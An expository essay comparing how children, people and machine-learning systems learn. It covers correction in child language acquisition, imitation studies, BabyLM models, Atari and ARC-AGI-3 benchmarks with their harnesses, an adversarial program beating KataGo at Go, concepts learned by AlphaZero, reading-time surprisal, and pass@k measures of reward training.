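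Even clear evidence of a prediction error in the human brain would not show that the error drives a particular choice, and working memory and habit better explained how Collins's participants matched pictures to keys. Burke and colleagues' timing rule has the same limitation when applied to people. A person can learn from one sentence that a tone means sugar, which a mouse needs about an hour and a half to discover.

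## What correction children receive

People have to learn a language before they can learn anything from a sentence in it. Patel's example of guessing and being corrected was a child who tries to say a word and gets it wrong. Researchers have argued for more than fifty years about how often adults correct children's mistakes and whether children need the correction.

### Truth before grammar

Much of the argument goes back to recordings of three American children, known as Adam, Eve and Sarah. The psychologist Roger Brown and his students made them between 1962 and 1966, according to TalkBank, which archives the transcripts. Eve was 18 months old when her recordings began, and Sarah was just over five when hers ended. In 1970 Brown and Camille Hanlon searched the transcripts for replies such as "That's right" and "That's wrong", and checked whether the child's preceding sentence was grammatical.

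They found that the parents' approval depended on whether a sentence was true, with no sign that it depended on grammar. When Adam said "And Walt Disney comes on Tuesday", which was grammatical, his mother answered "No, he does not". When Eve said of her mother "He a girl", her mother told her that was right. A learner trained only on this evaluative feedback would have no reason to improve its grammar. Brown noted the paradox that such training usually produces adults who speak grammatically and are not notably truthful.

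The finding puzzled linguists. A child who says "goed" hears plenty of correct sentences, but if nobody objects to "goed", the child could keep treating it as an alternative to "went". Researchers use the term "negative evidence" for information that a sentence is not part of the language. If children learn without it, something else must stop them from generalising too far. Followers of Noam Chomsky argued that children are born with constraints on the grammars they consider.

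Seedhouse (2010), in *How Research Methodologies Influence Findings*, objects that Brown and Hanlon counted only explicit verdicts. In one two-hour recording, Adam, aged three years and four months, asked "did he took his pencil sharpener?" His mother repeated the question with "take" in place of "took", and a few turns later Adam asked "did he take it?" Brown and Hanlon's search would have missed this correction because his mother did not say "no" or "that's wrong". The exchange is weak evidence that Adam learned anything from her, though, since children often alternate between right and wrong forms for months and he may already have known "take".

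### Corrections in passing

Chouinard and Clark (2003), in *Adult reformulations of child errors as negative evidence*, looked for replies like this one over a longer period. They followed five children between the ages of two and four, three learning English and two learning French. Adults often checked what a child meant by repeating it in the correct form, and they corrected errors this way significantly more often than they repeated error-free sentences. The rates were similar for errors of pronunciation, word endings, vocabulary and sentence structure. *Conversation et Reformulation dans l'Acquisition du Langage* reports that adults reformulated 40 to 60 per cent of the errors children made before the age of three and a half. In one of its examples, a French two-year-old says that a lorry has "neus", his mother agrees that it has "pneus" (tyres), and he repeats "pneus".

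A reformulation is instructive feedback because it supplies the right form. It also shows where the error was, since the child knows what he meant and can compare the two versions. Chouinard and Clark found several signs that children notice reformulations. The children repeated the corrected word, said "yeah" before going on, or rejected the adult's version when the adult had misunderstood them. These reactions show that children attend to the correction at the time, but not that it improves their speech a month later.

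Marcus (1993), in *Negative evidence in language acquisition*, had already argued that feedback of this kind is too noisy for children to rely on, because parents also repeat correct sentences and let many errors pass. He drew on studies such as *Brown & Hanlon revisited*, in which Hirsh-Pasek, Treiman and Schneiderman observed 40 mothers with their children in the early 1980s. Mothers of two-year-olds repeated about 21 per cent of ungrammatical sentences and 12 per cent of grammatical ones. At those rates, if a child thinks there is an even chance that a sentence is wrong, hearing it repeated should raise that chance to 64 per cent, and not hearing it repeated should lower it to 47 per cent. Marcus calculated that a child would have to say exactly the same sentence more than 85 times to be reasonably sure that it was ungrammatical. He added that no kind of noisy feedback reached all children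 at all ages for all types of error.

Marcus's calculation treats a reply as a pass or fail mark. A child who notices that an adult has replaced "took" with "take" learns much more from that one reply than whether the sentence was right. Marcus accepted that a reply such as "I ate the food", after a child's "I eated the food", could help if the child recognised it as a correction. A 1997 experiment by Matthew Saxton suggests that children can recognise such corrections. He taught young children invented verbs with irregular past tenses, and they used the right form more often when an adult supplied it straight after their own mistake than when they had simply heard it.

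Correction can therefore help a child, but it's hard to believe that every child needs it. A 2019 study of the Tsimane, who farm and forage in the Bolivian Amazon, found that people addressed children under four for less than a minute per daylight hour, but Tsimane children still grow up speaking Tsimane.

### Learning from what nobody says

A child may not need to be told that "mouses" is wrong if he expects to hear it and never does. Ramscar and colleagues' (2013) model of plurals, like the Rescorla-Wagner rule, learns from the difference between the word the child expects and the word the child hears. The model predicted that practice with regular plurals such as "rats" would make younger children say "mouses" more and older children say it less. Their experiment with four-year-olds and six-year-olds found both effects.

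In an earlier study by Ramscar and Yarlett (2007), children got better at irregular plurals over a series of sessions by producing them, errors included, with no feedback. Ramscar and Yarlett suggest that children are trying to reproduce forms they have heard, and that their memory of "mice" gradually catches up with the stronger habit of adding an "s".

Pretraining solves the puzzle of negative evidence in much the same way. Nobody shows a language model a list of ungrammatical sentences, but whenever "mice" appears in the text, the update lowers the probability of "mouses", as it did with "table" when the right token was "shelf". If Ramscar's account is right, children learn much of their grammar from this kind of silent correction while listening. This is a real similarity between children and language models, though not the one in Patel's example.

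### One guess at a time, or all at once

Besides grammar, a child has to learn what words mean. When an adult says "dog" in a room that also contains a ball and a shoe, the child has to work out which thing the word refers to. In one account, called propose but verify, the learner picks a single meaning and keeps it until a later scene contradicts it. In the other, the learner gradually builds a record of which things tend to be present when the word is used.

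In the key experiment for the first account, John Trueswell, Lila Gleitman and colleagues (2013) played invented words to adults, who each time chose one of five pictures as the meaning. The right picture appeared every time a word was played, but the other four changed. People who had chosen correctly the last time they heard a word tended to choose correctly again. Those who had chosen wrongly did no better than chance, even though the right picture had been on the screen with the word before. They had apparently remembered their guess and forgotten everything else in the scene. A later study by Trueswell's group found that two- and three-year-olds also kept track of only one meaning for each word.

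Evidence for the second account comes from Linda Smith and Chen Yu (2008), who tested infants of 12 and 14 months. Each of 30 slides showed two objects while the infant heard two invented words, with nothing to indicate which word went with which object. There were six words, so each was heard ten times. The object it named appeared all ten times, and each of the other five objects appeared with it about twice. After less than four minutes, infants looked longer at the right object when they heard a word.

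An infant who tested one guess at a time could also have passed Smith and Yu's test, because the next slide would usually rule out a wrong guess but never a right one. Trueswell's result is harder to dismiss, but it depends on how much people have to remember. Daniel Yurovsky and Michael Frank (2015) varied the number of objects and the delay between a word's appearances. People remembered their own guess best. They also remembered the other objects, though less well, and this memory weakened further with more objects and longer delays.

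The two accounts differ in the same way as the two updates for "shelf". A learner with one guess gets feedback on that guess alone, as in REINFORCE, while a learner who gathers statistics adjusts everything at once, as in pretraining. Propose but verify is the closest match in language learning to "guessing and being corrected", because the learner makes a guess that can fail. But the correction comes from the next scene and doesn't require a teacher.

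### Whether children imitate

Sutton and Patel disagreed partly about this absence of a teacher. Patel said that children begin by imitating, and Sutton answered "No, of course not." He sees infants waving their hands and moving their eyes without anyone showing them which movements to make. He said that supervised learning "is not something that happens in nature" and that squirrels learn about the world without going to school.

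In reply, Patel cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who studies how knowledge builds up over generations. Nobody in the Arctic could reason out every step of hunting a seal and preparing the meat safely, so each generation must start by copying its elders. Sutton agreed with this account but called it "a small thing on top of basic trial-and-error learning".

Henrich's *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) describes a case where trial and error can fail completely. Some varieties of cassava, a root crop, contain cyanide. Tukanoan women in the Amazon scrape, grate, wash and boil it, and leave part of it to stand for two days. Boiling alone removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate illness, so a cook who experimented would conclude that the other steps were unnecessary. The remaining poison does its harm over years, which makes credit assignment so hard that trial and error like that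 of Thorndike's cats could not link the harm to the skipped steps. People avoid the harm by copying the whole procedure, even if they don't know why it works.

Experiments support Sutton's view of the first weeks of life. In 2016 Janine Oostenbroek and colleagues tested 106 infants repeatedly up to the age of nine weeks, using eleven gestures. The infants were just as likely to make a gesture after seeing a different one, so they were not copying. This contradicts a famous 1977 study, which reported that newborns copy adults who stick out their tongues.

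Patricia Kuhl and Andrew Meltzoff (1996) played vowels to infants between 12 and 20 weeks old, and the infants' sounds became more like the vowel they had heard. At 14 months, children copy actions they have no practical reason to copy. In a 2002 experiment by György Gergely and colleagues, an adult switched on a lamp by pressing it with her forehead. When her hands were free, 69 per cent of the infants later used their foreheads too, compared with 21 per cent when she had been holding a blanket around herself. The infants seemed to understand that she had used her head in the second case because her hands were busy.

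In a study by Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten (2005), children and chimpanzees watched an adult take a reward out of a box after several actions, some of them useless. When the box was transparent and showed which actions did nothing, chimpanzees left those out, but three- and four-year-olds still copied them. Sutton may be right about squirrels, but it doesn't follow that he is right about children, whose readiness to copy steps that seem pointless is what someone learning to prepare cassava needs.

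These experiments don't refute Sutton's subtler point that an infant may want to make the same sound as his mother but has no examples of the movements that produce it. Kuhl and Meltzoff's infants heard a vowel and had to find out for themselves what to do with their tongues. A language model, by contrast, is given the exact output it should have produced, which is the token in the text. People who learn by imitation usually know what result to aim for but have to find the actions by trying.

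Parents' reactions can guide that search. Michael Goldstein, Andrew King and Meredith West (2003) asked some mothers of eight-month-olds to smile, move closer and touch their babies immediately after the babies babbled. Other mothers did the same things at times unrelated to the babbling. Only the first group's babbling became more like speech. The mothers gave them no word to copy, so their reactions were evaluative feedback. This finding is the best support in this work for Thorndike's account of babbling.

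Children also experiment when nobody rewards them. Aimee Stahl and Lisa Feigenson (2015) showed 11-month-olds a toy that seemed to pass through a solid wall or float in the air. The infants then preferred to play with that toy. They tended to bang it if it had gone through the wall and drop it if it had floated. They were choosing what evidence to gather next, which a model in pretraining can't do.

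Demonstration can also make children explore less. In a 2011 study by Elizabeth Bonawitz and colleagues, preschool children played with a toy that did several things. When an adult deliberately taught them that it squeaked, they explored it less and discovered fewer of its other functions than children who had been given no lesson. They seem to have assumed that a teacher would have shown them anything else worth knowing. Children therefore use both of the methods that Sutton and Patel were defending, and one can limit their use of the other.

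### How much language a child hears

*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) cites evidence that children process sentences much as adults do by age five, after hearing about 50 million words, or roughly 27,000 a day. DeepSeek reported pretraining the base model of R1 on 14.8 trillion tokens. If a token is three-quarters of a word, this is more than 200,000 times as many words as a five-year-old has heard. Alibaba reported 36 trillion tokens for its Qwen3 models, released in 2025.

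Children and models also learn from different kinds of language. *Language Learning in LLMs and Babies* (Fyshe, 2025) compares pretraining to sitting a baby in front of random web pages all day. Adults talking to babies use short sentences about toys, food and whatever is in view, at least in Western cultures. Word counts also leave out everything the child sees and touches while hearing the words, so the ratio measures only how much text a model needs when it learns from text alone.

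### Models on a child's allowance

Since 2023, researchers have competed in the BabyLM Challenge to train the best language model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller category. The usual test of grammar uses pairs of sentences such as "The dogs bark" and "The dogs barks", and counts how often the model gives the correct one a higher probability. Choosing at random would score 50 per cent. In Bazin and colleagues' review, the best model scored 81 per cent after training on 10 million words and 86 per cent on 100 million, while individual people score close to 90. A plain GPT-2, which only predicts the next token, scored 75 per cent on 100 million words.

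Most of the learning therefore happens within the first 10 million words, less than a child hears in two years. Rozner, Weissweiler and Shain (2025) likewise found that models trained on about that much text learn a wide range of grammatical constructions, including some hard ones. But Bazin and colleagues report that models do badly on the rarer constructions at the centre of Chomsky's argument. On a set of these, a GPT-2 trained on 10 million words scored 65 per cent, and on forming questions it was hardly better than chance, even with five times as much text. These results therefore don't show that a child could learn grammar without innate constraints, but they don't rule it out either, since a better learner might manage it on the same words.

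Models may also go through their data up to ten times, so the allowance of 100 million words becomes a billion words of training. The organisers of an earlier round argued that people, too, can return to what they remember hearing, but Bazin and colleagues object that this assumes a lot about children's memory. Only about a tenth of the best-scoring model's training text was speech to children, and a third came from Cosmopedia, a collection generated by a larger language model.

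Training models on speech addressed to children has had mixed results, though one would expect such speech to suit them if they learned as children do. GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words of child-directed speech did as well on the grammar test as others trained on the same amount of Wikipedia. *Learning from Child-directed Speech in Two-language Scenarios* (2026) found that child-directed speech helped with judgments of grammar when a model learned one language, while Wikipedia was better for tasks about meaning.

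The order of learning differs more clearly. Babies' first words include "mommy", "hi" and "yum yum". Fyshe contrasts these with the first words that language models master, such as "on", "you" and "his", which are the words that occur most often. The BabyLM organisers now test whether models learn words in the same order as children. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) reports a significantly negative correlation between the two orders for the standard GPT-2. It found no reliable correlation for one of its own models, which was among the highest-ranked entries in that year's competition.

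Training a model on images as well as words brings it closer to a child's situation. In 2024 Wai Keen Vong, Brenden Lake and colleagues used 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months, about 1 per cent of his waking life. They paired 37,500 utterances with images recorded at the same time, and trained a network to represent an utterance and an image similarly if they matched and differently if they didn't. On a test with 22 words, such as "ball" and "crib", the network picked the right picture out of four 62 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by chance.

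Nobody had labelled the images or corrected the network, and it never had to produce words. Its success shows that the gradual account of word learning can work for some nouns on real, messy data. But the test pictures came from the same child's video, and the score fell to 35 per cent on photographs of unfamiliar objects against a plain background.

### A student that tries and a teacher that shows

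Ma, Wang and Chai (2024), in *Babysit A Language Model From Scratch*, built something much closer to Patel's picture. A student model, starting with random parameters, reads the first five tokens of a sentence and writes the rest. A teacher, the same kind of model after full training, completes the same opening. A third model then scores both versions by estimating how far into its training a model would normally write so well. In the notation of the paper, the reward is

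r = log(n̂ / n)

where n is the number of training steps the student has taken and n̂ is the step at which such writing usually appears. A sentence typical of step 5,000 earns +1 at step 500, with logarithms to base 10, and −1 at step 50,000. Early words get praise that the same words would not get later, as with a child. RL updates the student on both its own attempt and the teacher's version, and after each such update come three ordinary pretraining updates.

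Ma and colleagues also trained some students with only trying and others with only being shown, to separate the effects of the two. They recorded when a word's surprisal (the student's error on it) had fallen halfway from its highest to its lowest level. The table converts their results for words that children learn early into training steps.

| Training | Steps on the BabyLM text | Steps on a collection of books |
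|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 850 | 1,000 |
| With scored attempts | 720 | 1,120 |
| With scored demonstrations | 300 | 460 |
| With both | 130 | 290 |

Scores for its own attempts hardly helped the student and slowed its learning when it trained on the books. Demonstrations cut the learning time by more than half, and adding attempts to the demonstrations cut it further. A beginner's attempts are nearly all poor, so it can learn little from scores alone, as with groups of answers that are all wrong. Once it has a good version of the same sentence, its own attempt becomes useful for contrast, much as the children in Saxton's study gained from hearing the right verb straight after their mistake. When the researchers stopped the teacher from using 40 chosen words, the student learned those words more slowly.

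The advantage was temporary, and by the end of training the student had learned about as many words as one trained only on text and did about as well on other language tasks. The early gain also depended on the training of other models. The teacher had already been through 100,000 steps of training, and the scoring model was built on Llama 2, which had been trained on about two trillion tokens. Ma and colleagues warn against applying the results to children.

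They also report that the words the student used often in its attempts were ones it learned well, and call this "practice makes perfect". But the number of attempts and the student's knowledge both rise throughout training, so they would correlate even if practice had no effect. The comparison between students that made attempts and students that didn't is better evidence that practice helps.

In 2025 the BabyLM Challenge invited other teams to try teaching, and *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. In the winning entry, the student continued stories and a Llama model scored each continuation for coherence, readability and creativity. In the organisers' own entry, a teacher rewrote the student's text, and training favoured the rewritten version. The two entries scored almost the same on language tasks, at 54.4 and 54.1. A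 GPT-2 trained only on the standard text scored 55.4, and the best model without a teacher scored 63.0.

On a separate measure of how closely models resemble people, for example in which words slow readers down, the winning student scored 20.8 and the plain GPT-2 17.1. The best score without a teacher was 31.5, from a different model, one in the 10-million-word category. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) reports a similarly disappointing result from training on conversation with rewards inspired by child development. Charpentier and colleagues conclude that interaction does not yet work as well as plain pretraining on human-written text, even though the students' teachers had been trained on far more language than any child will ever hear.

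## People and machines learning the same task

Children and BabyLM models hear different kinds of language, so a difference in their results may come from the language rather than the learner. Researchers can reduce this uncertainty by giving people and machines the same task. They have usually chosen video games, because both can start as beginners and the game records the score.

### Atari

In 2015 Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind trained a neural network called DQN on 49 Atari 2600 games. It learned each game separately by reinforcement learning, using the screen image and the score. On 29 games it reached at least three-quarters of a professional tester's score. But the tester had practised each game for about two hours, while DQN had played each one for the equivalent of 38 days.

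Two years later, Pedro Tsividis and colleagues recorded people's first minutes on several Atari games. People played well within minutes, while the best agents of the time needed hundreds of hours. People who first read the game's manual or watched somebody else play scored higher from the start, but DQN could not use either kind of help.

People also bring knowledge that no experimenter gives them. In 2018 Rachit Dubey and colleagues built a platform game with ladders, spikes, a key and a door, then made versions that hid familiar cues without changing the rules. People finished the original in about two minutes but could take more than twenty when the cues were hidden. Turning the key and the spikes into plain coloured squares hurt their performance less than hiding which parts of the screen were objects. An RL agent needed about four million actions, or 37 hours of play, with or without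 the cues.

On these figures, the agent needed roughly a thousand times as long as people in the original game and a hundred times as long in the disguised one. Familiar cues therefore explain much of the human advantage. The rest may come from knowledge that redrawing the game cannot remove, such as the expectation that a game has a goal.

Later agents needed much less practice. In a test that became standard, an agent gets 100,000 actions, about two hours of play, on each of 26 Atari games. Researchers express the result as

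(agent's score − random player's score) / (human tester's score − random player's score)

so that 100 per cent matches the tester. In 2021 Weirui Ye and colleagues' EfficientZero reached a mean of 194 per cent and a median of 109. A few games with enormous scores pull the mean up, and the median shows that the agent matched or beat the tester on about half of the games. EfficientZero learns to predict how a game will respond, plans its moves using those predictions, and goes over its two hours of recorded play many times.

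This roughly closed the gap at two hours, but people already play well after a few minutes. Tsividis and colleagues came closer to that speed in 2021 with EMPA, an agent that learned 90 simple games about as quickly as people did. They had built in some of the knowledge that Dubey's players brought with them, namely that a game consists of objects that affect one another, so EMPA only had to work out which rules applied.

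### Games without instructions

The leading test of this kind in 2026 is ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes their design. Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, and the player can use at most five keys, an undo button and a click. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or what counts as winning. The first level is easy, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. Only 25 of the games are public, which makes it harder for developers to train on the rest.

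The designers left out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". They kept solid objects, gravity, bouncing and things that pursue goals, reasoning that everybody understands these without special training. The players in Dubey's study slowed down most when they lost cues about objects, so the games still suit a learner who sees the world as people do.

The score measures how few actions a machine needs the first time it meets a game. For each level it finishes, the machine gets

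level score = (h / a)²

where a is the number of actions it took and h is a human baseline. If the baseline is 10 actions and the machine takes 20, it scores 25 per cent. If it takes 100, the formula gives 1 per cent. Later levels count for more, and a machine can earn a little extra for beating the baseline. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking is free for both sides. ARC Prize stops a run at about five times the human number of actions, which means that a level finished at the last moment earns about 4 per cent. A machine could therefore finish many levels and still have a very low score.

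The human figures come from paid 90-minute sessions at a test centre in San Francisco. Players had one attempt at each game. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, players received the same information as the models, and neither group was told the name of the test.

ARC Prize says that people can solve 100 per cent of the games, but this means that at least two of the about ten people who tried each game finished it. In its published records for the 25 public games, which are the easier ones, players solved the whole game in 145 of 342 plays (42 per cent). The baseline for each level is the median player among those who completed it. A machine that scores 100 per cent has therefore done considerably better than a typical member of the public.

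### From half a per cent to 100

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5 per cent. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the figure was 7.8 per cent by July. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 62.7 and 99.9 per cent for one model under two set-ups. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that a model reached 100 per cent for the first time in the results published on 4 December.

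| Results published | Model | Standard set-up | Set-up that keeps the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| December 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The set-ups differ in the harness, the software that shows the game to the model and passes on its moves. With the standard harness in the September test, the model carried forward only the notes it wrote. The other harness kept the model's earlier reasoning from move to move and condensed long histories instead of cutting them off.

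In July, OpenAI had argued for such a change in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model could see its past moves and brief notes but not the plans behind them. Once the record grew long, the model also lost the oldest moves. With both preserved, its score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent while it wrote a sixth as much text, according to IT之家 (2026), in *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%*. On one public game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but Sol finished all six levels with OpenAI's. Eight of the eleven people who tried that game had finished it.

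The headline of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits the higher September score to the harness. That seems too harsh. A person who presses a key remembers why without having to write it down, so a harness that erases a model's reasons gives it a handicap that no human player had. The standard harness is useful for comparing companies' models on equal terms, but one that keeps those reasons gives a fairer comparison with people.

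Some harnesses contribute more than memory. Before the launch, researchers at Duke University built one that lets a model run code to search its record of the game. With it, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a version of one game but stayed at 0 on another, which only 2 of 14 people finished. Zeng and colleagues' harness has the model write the rules of the game as a computer program, check the program against everything seen so far, and use it to plan moves. This resembles EMPA, except that a general language model writes the program. Their 99 per cent score covers only the public games. They also used another model to rerun games that scored below 80 and kept the better result, while human players had no second attempt.

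None of these models changes its parameters while it plays. Its guesses and their results go into its prompt or notes. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that tests an idea about the rules with a few moves, then records it as confirmed or ruled out. The agent scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard of the ARC-AGI-3 competition, running on a single graphics processor. A failed guess lets this agent rule out an idea, whereas GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. The winner of a small preview competition in 2025 instead used RL to train a network to predict which actions would change the screen. It scored 12.58 per cent, largely by trying as many actions as it could.

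"Guessing and being corrected" describes Frieder's agent well, as it does people playing the same games, but it is a much worse description of the pretraining that made the agent possible.

### What a fair comparison would hold equal

ARC-AGI-3 gives people and machines the same games, instructions and number of attempts, but the cost of an attempt differs. GPT-6 Astra's run, which scored 99.9 per cent, cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $340 a game. People earned around $130 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they solved, so a human attempt cost less than $20.

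Prior experience is harder to equalise. Adults have spent decades among solid objects, with senses shaped by evolution, and most have played some kind of game. Language models have been trained on text about games, and perhaps about the predecessors of ARC-AGI-3. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 on ARC-AGI-2, the prompt did not name the test or say which number stood for which colour. The model's reasoning still used the right colours, which suggests that its training data included similar puzzles. Nobody outside the companies that make the newest models knows how much those models have been trained on games that resemble ARC-AGI-3.

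Physical speed also affects the comparison, because a program can win a fast game by reacting sooner than a hand can move. DeepMind eventually limited AlphaStar, the agent it trained to play the strategy game StarCraft II, to 22 actions in any five seconds. ARC-AGI-3 avoids this problem because nothing in its games moves until the player acts.

Perception could still put machines at a disadvantage. A person sees a picture, while a model may get the same screen as 4,096 numbers. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that scores on these games depend more on perception than on planning. The ARC-AGI-3 paper disagrees, and cites the jump from 0 to 97.1 per cent as proof that models can perceive the screens. But the harness used to achieve that jump let the model write code to extract what it needed, which may have compensated for poor perception.

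In a 2020 article on human-machine comparisons, the psychologist Chaz Firestone borrowed a distinction from linguistics between competence, what a system knows, and performance, what it does on a particular occasion. A system can know something but fail to show it because of an unrelated limit. Firestone recommended giving machines human limits, giving people the machine's limits, or adapting the task to each.

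His examples included pictures that make image-recognition networks give absurd labels, such as a pattern of coloured static that a network labels a robin. Many researchers took these errors as proof that networks see nothing like people do, but a network has to choose from a fixed list of labels and can't answer "static that looks slightly like a robin". In 2019, Zhenglong Zhou and Firestone gave people the same kind of choice, and the participants picked the network's label far more often than chance would predict. In a 2018 experiment by Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues, people who saw a picture for less than a tenth of a second made some of the errors that the picture was designed to cause in networks.

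GPT-5.6 Sol's failure on the game it later finished clearly reflected a performance limit, since the model was the same both times. Human failures on ARC-AGI-3 may not show inability either. Players could spend 20 minutes or more on a game, but the median unsuccessful attempt lasted only 5.9 minutes. Many people apparently gave up early, perhaps to try to earn $5 on another game, and might have solved the game if they had continued.

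People can also use the distinction as an excuse, because if every failure counts as mere performance, no result could show that a machine lacks knowledge. Showing hidden competence requires a test in which the knowledge appears once the supposed obstacle is removed, as it did for Sol.

### Beating a champion at Go

Beginners at the board game Go learn in their first lesson that a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, a program trained by reinforcement learning on games against itself, plays far better than any person. In 2023 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat KataGo, and it won more than 97 per cent of games against a version playing at superhuman strength.

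The second program was bad at Go, and amateurs could beat it. It beat KataGo by luring it into forming a ring of stones, then slowly surrounding the ring. KataGo did not respond until it was too late to save the stones. One of the researchers, Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the trick and, without a computer's help, won 14 of 15 games against a program based on KataGo. Developers added such positions to KataGo's training, but in 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues found that newly trained attacking programs could still beat the improved versions.

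This is like asking a pupil who has recited the seven times table to work out 7 × 23. KataGo and a human champion can both win at Go, but KataGo's way of judging whether a group is safe fails on a ring-shaped group that a moderately good player can assess by counting. This is probably because such rings seldom arise in sensible games, so the mistake rarely led to a loss during self-play training.

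Human champions may have blind spots too, but nobody has been able to search for them the way the attacking program found KataGo's, by playing millions of games against an opponent that never changes. A person who lost this way once would look for the cause and probably avoid a second loss, while KataGo's parameters stay fixed after training. Still, KataGo had access to the whole board and time to calculate, so better playing conditions would not have helped, and the fault appears to lie in what it had learned.

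### What grandmasters could learn from AlphaZero

Chess provides evidence on the other side. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned the game in 2017 from the rules alone, playing 44 million games against itself over its full training. Thomas McGrath and colleagues reported in 2022 that they could predict many human chess concepts, such as the balance of pieces and the safety of the king, from the activity inside its network, although nobody had taught it these concepts. But it reached them by a different route. Early in training, AlphaZero tried many different opening moves and gradually narrowed its choice, whereas recorded human play began with a few favourites and became more varied.

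Lisa Schut and colleagues then looked for ideas AlphaZero used that people lacked. They searched the network's activity for patterns that separated the lines of play it chose from those it rejected. They kept a pattern only if it was uncommon in human games and another network could learn it from examples. Four grandmasters tried to solve positions that depended on these ideas, studied AlphaZero's moves in similar positions, and then tried new ones. All four found AlphaZero's move more often in the new positions than in the first set.

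Four players are too few to show how large the benefit is, and the researchers had chosen the ideas because they could be taught. But the result shows that a machine trained only by self-play can acquire knowledge that people can recognise and use. Similar training methods gave KataGo its blind spot, so the method alone does not determine whether what a machine learns will match what people know.

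### Expected words and misleading sentences

Predicting the next word is the closest thing to a shared language task. People do it continually as they read, and they spend less time on words they expected. Psychologists measure how unexpected a word is by its surprisal, the same quantity as the pretraining error. If reading is mainly prediction, a language model's surprisal should predict where people slow down and by how much.

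A strict test uses sentences that readers tend to misread at first. In "The hiker found the dog was a delightful companion", most people first think the hiker found a dog, and stumble at "was". Adding "that" after "found" removes the problem. Researchers use ordinary sentences to estimate how many milliseconds each unit of surprisal adds to reading time, then calculate how much longer readers should take at "was" in the version without "that". *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (Yoshida, Isono and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which such predictions were only a tenth to a thirtieth of the real delay.

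In that study, readers pressed a button to reveal each word, so a single time covered all their mental processing of it. In *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty*, Timkey, Huang and colleagues (2026) instead tracked the eyes of people who could see the whole sentence. They compared data from 368 readers with 409 sets of surprisal estimates from language models of many designs. Surprisal predicted the extra time fairly well when the eyes moved on from the critical word to the next one, but it did not explain how often the eyes jumped back or how long people spent rereading. The pattern was much the same for all the models.

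Timkey and colleagues conclude that prediction accounts for the routine part of reading, and that noticing and repairing a misreading is a separate process. A statistical model by Paape (2026) that treats being misled and recovering from it as separate sources of difficulty also fits human reading better than GPT-2's surprisal does.

Yoshida and colleagues question whether a separate repair process is necessary. They trained versions of GPT-2 further so that surprisal would match people's reading times on misleading sentences. The new models predicted the delays on misleading sentences they had not seen, and also predicted reading times on ordinary text better than before. People's expectations may therefore just differ from those of standard language models. But the training data came from the button-press task, and the probabilities of a model fitted to those times could reflect time spent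 on repair as well as expectations. Timkey and colleagues' eye-movement data are better for distinguishing the two. Yoshida and colleagues themselves ask what evidence could refute a theory that can be made to fit in this way.

A model can become less like a person as it gets better at predicting the next word. In *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Reading Time Best*, Michaelov and Levy (2026) try to explain the finding that the strongest next-word predictors have become worse at predicting reading times. They propose that reading time depends on simple statistics about which words occur together in short sequences, while large models have learned far more complicated patterns. Among the models they compared, those whose probabilities were closest to these simple statistics best matched readers' eye movements.

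The studies compare a language model's word probabilities with human delays, but they don't test whether the model can work out what the hiker found. A model could assign a modest surprisal to "was" because it had kept both readings of the sentence open. It also has access to every earlier word in its prompt at each step, so it doesn't need anything like a backward eye movement. Zhang Jiaxin (2026) reported Timkey and colleagues' findings under the headline *会“说人话”的AI为何“读不懂人话”* (why AI that talks like people can't understand them), but the experiment found only that predicting words does not account for everything people do when they read.

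## What reward training changes in a language model

AlphaZero began with random moves, so its skill at chess came from playing. A language model has already been pretrained when RL begins. If it solves more problems after RL, the training may have taught it something new, or may only have made it more likely to produce solutions it could already produce occasionally. *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026) calls these the creation view and the sharpening view.

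### Counting attempts

Researchers try to tell the two apart by letting a model attempt each problem many times. The measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If a model succeeds with probability p each time, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem 2 per cent of the time has a pass@10 of 18 per cent and a pass@256 of 99.4 per cent. Now suppose that a test has two problems, and that RL makes the model much better at problem A but unable to solve problem B:

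| Model | Success on A | Success on B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 30% | 2% | 16% | 99.7% |
| After RL | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

On one attempt the trained model does almost three times as well, but it can no longer solve half of the test at all.

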